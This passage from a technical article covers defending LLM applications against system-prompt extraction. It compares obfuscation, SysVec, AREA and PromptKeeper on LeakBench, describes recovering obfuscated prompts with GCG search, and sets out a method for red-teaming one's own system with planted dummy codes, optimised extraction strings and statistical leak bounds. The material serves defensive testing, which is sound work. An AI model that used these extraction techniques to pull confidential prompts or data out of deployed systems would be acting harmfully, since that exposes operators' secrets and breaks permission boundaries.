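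The second version is a soft prompt, which gradient descent adjusts directly. Pape and colleagues used BLEU to measure how closely Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched those it gave under the original prompt. On one set of questions, the score was 18 with no prompt, 40 with the soft prompt and 37 for a second run with the original prompt. The soft prompt probably scored higher than the original because they recorded the best score from any point in the search.

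The secrecy test used the 105 handwritten queries of Zhang and colleagues, with five replies sampled for each. Depending on the prompt, an average of 2.5 to 18 queries extracted a complete copy of the ordinary version, while none extracted the obfuscated one. An attacker with both the model's weights and the replacement vectors could recover fragments of the prompt. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens produced mostly nonsense, but a GCG search for readable text with the same effect found phrases such as "pirate accent".

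The secrets in these tests were mostly one-line instructions about style. A chatbot that talks like a pirate reveals such an instruction through its replies, whatever its context contains. Longer prompts with many rules are harder to replace, because the sample questions may never trigger some of the rules. LeakBench shows this drawback. The table gives a language model's ratings for Llama 3.1 8B on scales from 1 to 10. SysVec, a related method, encodes the system prompt as vectors inside the model.

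| Protection | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary answers | Same behaviour as the unprotected application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The same team designed AREA and built the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The team's trial with three agents supports the same conclusion, though. Obfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent with a simple persona, but not that of an agent with many rules or one that had to retrieve documents. Obfuscation also ties the prompt to one model, and nobody can check what the obfuscated prompt does by reading it.

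### Testing one's own system

The tester should use a copy of the system in which dummy secrets replace the real ones. One can be a random 12-character code in the system prompt. The model cannot guess the code, so a reply that contains it proves a leak. A code reveals only exact copying, so the tester should also plant an odd rule that would still be recognisable in a paraphrase. For example, a dentist's prompt could promise a free toothbrush to anyone who books for the 17th. The tester can also put another code in documents that the test user has no permission to read. If that code appears in a reply, the permission check has failed.

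The test should include both handwritten requests and optimised strings. LeakBench combines queries from online security communities, attacks from research papers and the strings published with PLeak. A tester who has the weights of the model, or of a closely related one, should also optimise new strings with the protection switched on, since strings made for an unprotected system may fail against a protected one for trivial reasons. The search should use shadow prompts, and the final test should use other prompts, including some of a different kind. The tester needs to set any filter or detector thresholds before the final test, using separate attacks.

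Testers need to run each attack several times at the temperature the real service uses. In the June 2026 study, the researchers sent every query ten times and required at least seven consistent replies, because they usually had no original prompt to compare the replies with. If testers have planted a code in the confidential text, seeing it in one reply out of ten is enough to show a leak.

Two further runs help to interpret the result:

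- The same attacks with the protection switched off. If they fail there too, their failure against the protected system is no evidence that the protection works.
- A harmless control, consisting of ordinary questions sent to the protected system. LeakBench uses about 100 for each prompt. Some should touch on the protected rules, such as a patient asking for a discount. The tester counts refusals, false alarms and wrong answers, and compares them with those of the unprotected system.

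A test without a single leak still leaves room for a real risk. If each attempt leaks with probability p, the chance of seeing no leak in 100 independent attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If 100 attempts produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker has a better than even chance of a leak within 24 attempts. The highest rate still compatible with a test that finds no leaks is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a leak. The same calculation applies to false alarms. A detector that flags none of 100 harmless questions may still flag about 3% of them in use.

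The calculation requires independent attempts, so ten samples from each of ten strings don't count as 100 attempts. The repeated samples show how reliably each string fails, but only ten strings have been tested. If none of them leaks, up to 26% of similar strings could still work, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). If 100 different strings were tested and none leaked, that figure would fall to about 3%. It would apply only to strings made in the same way, and a better optimiser could still find one that works.
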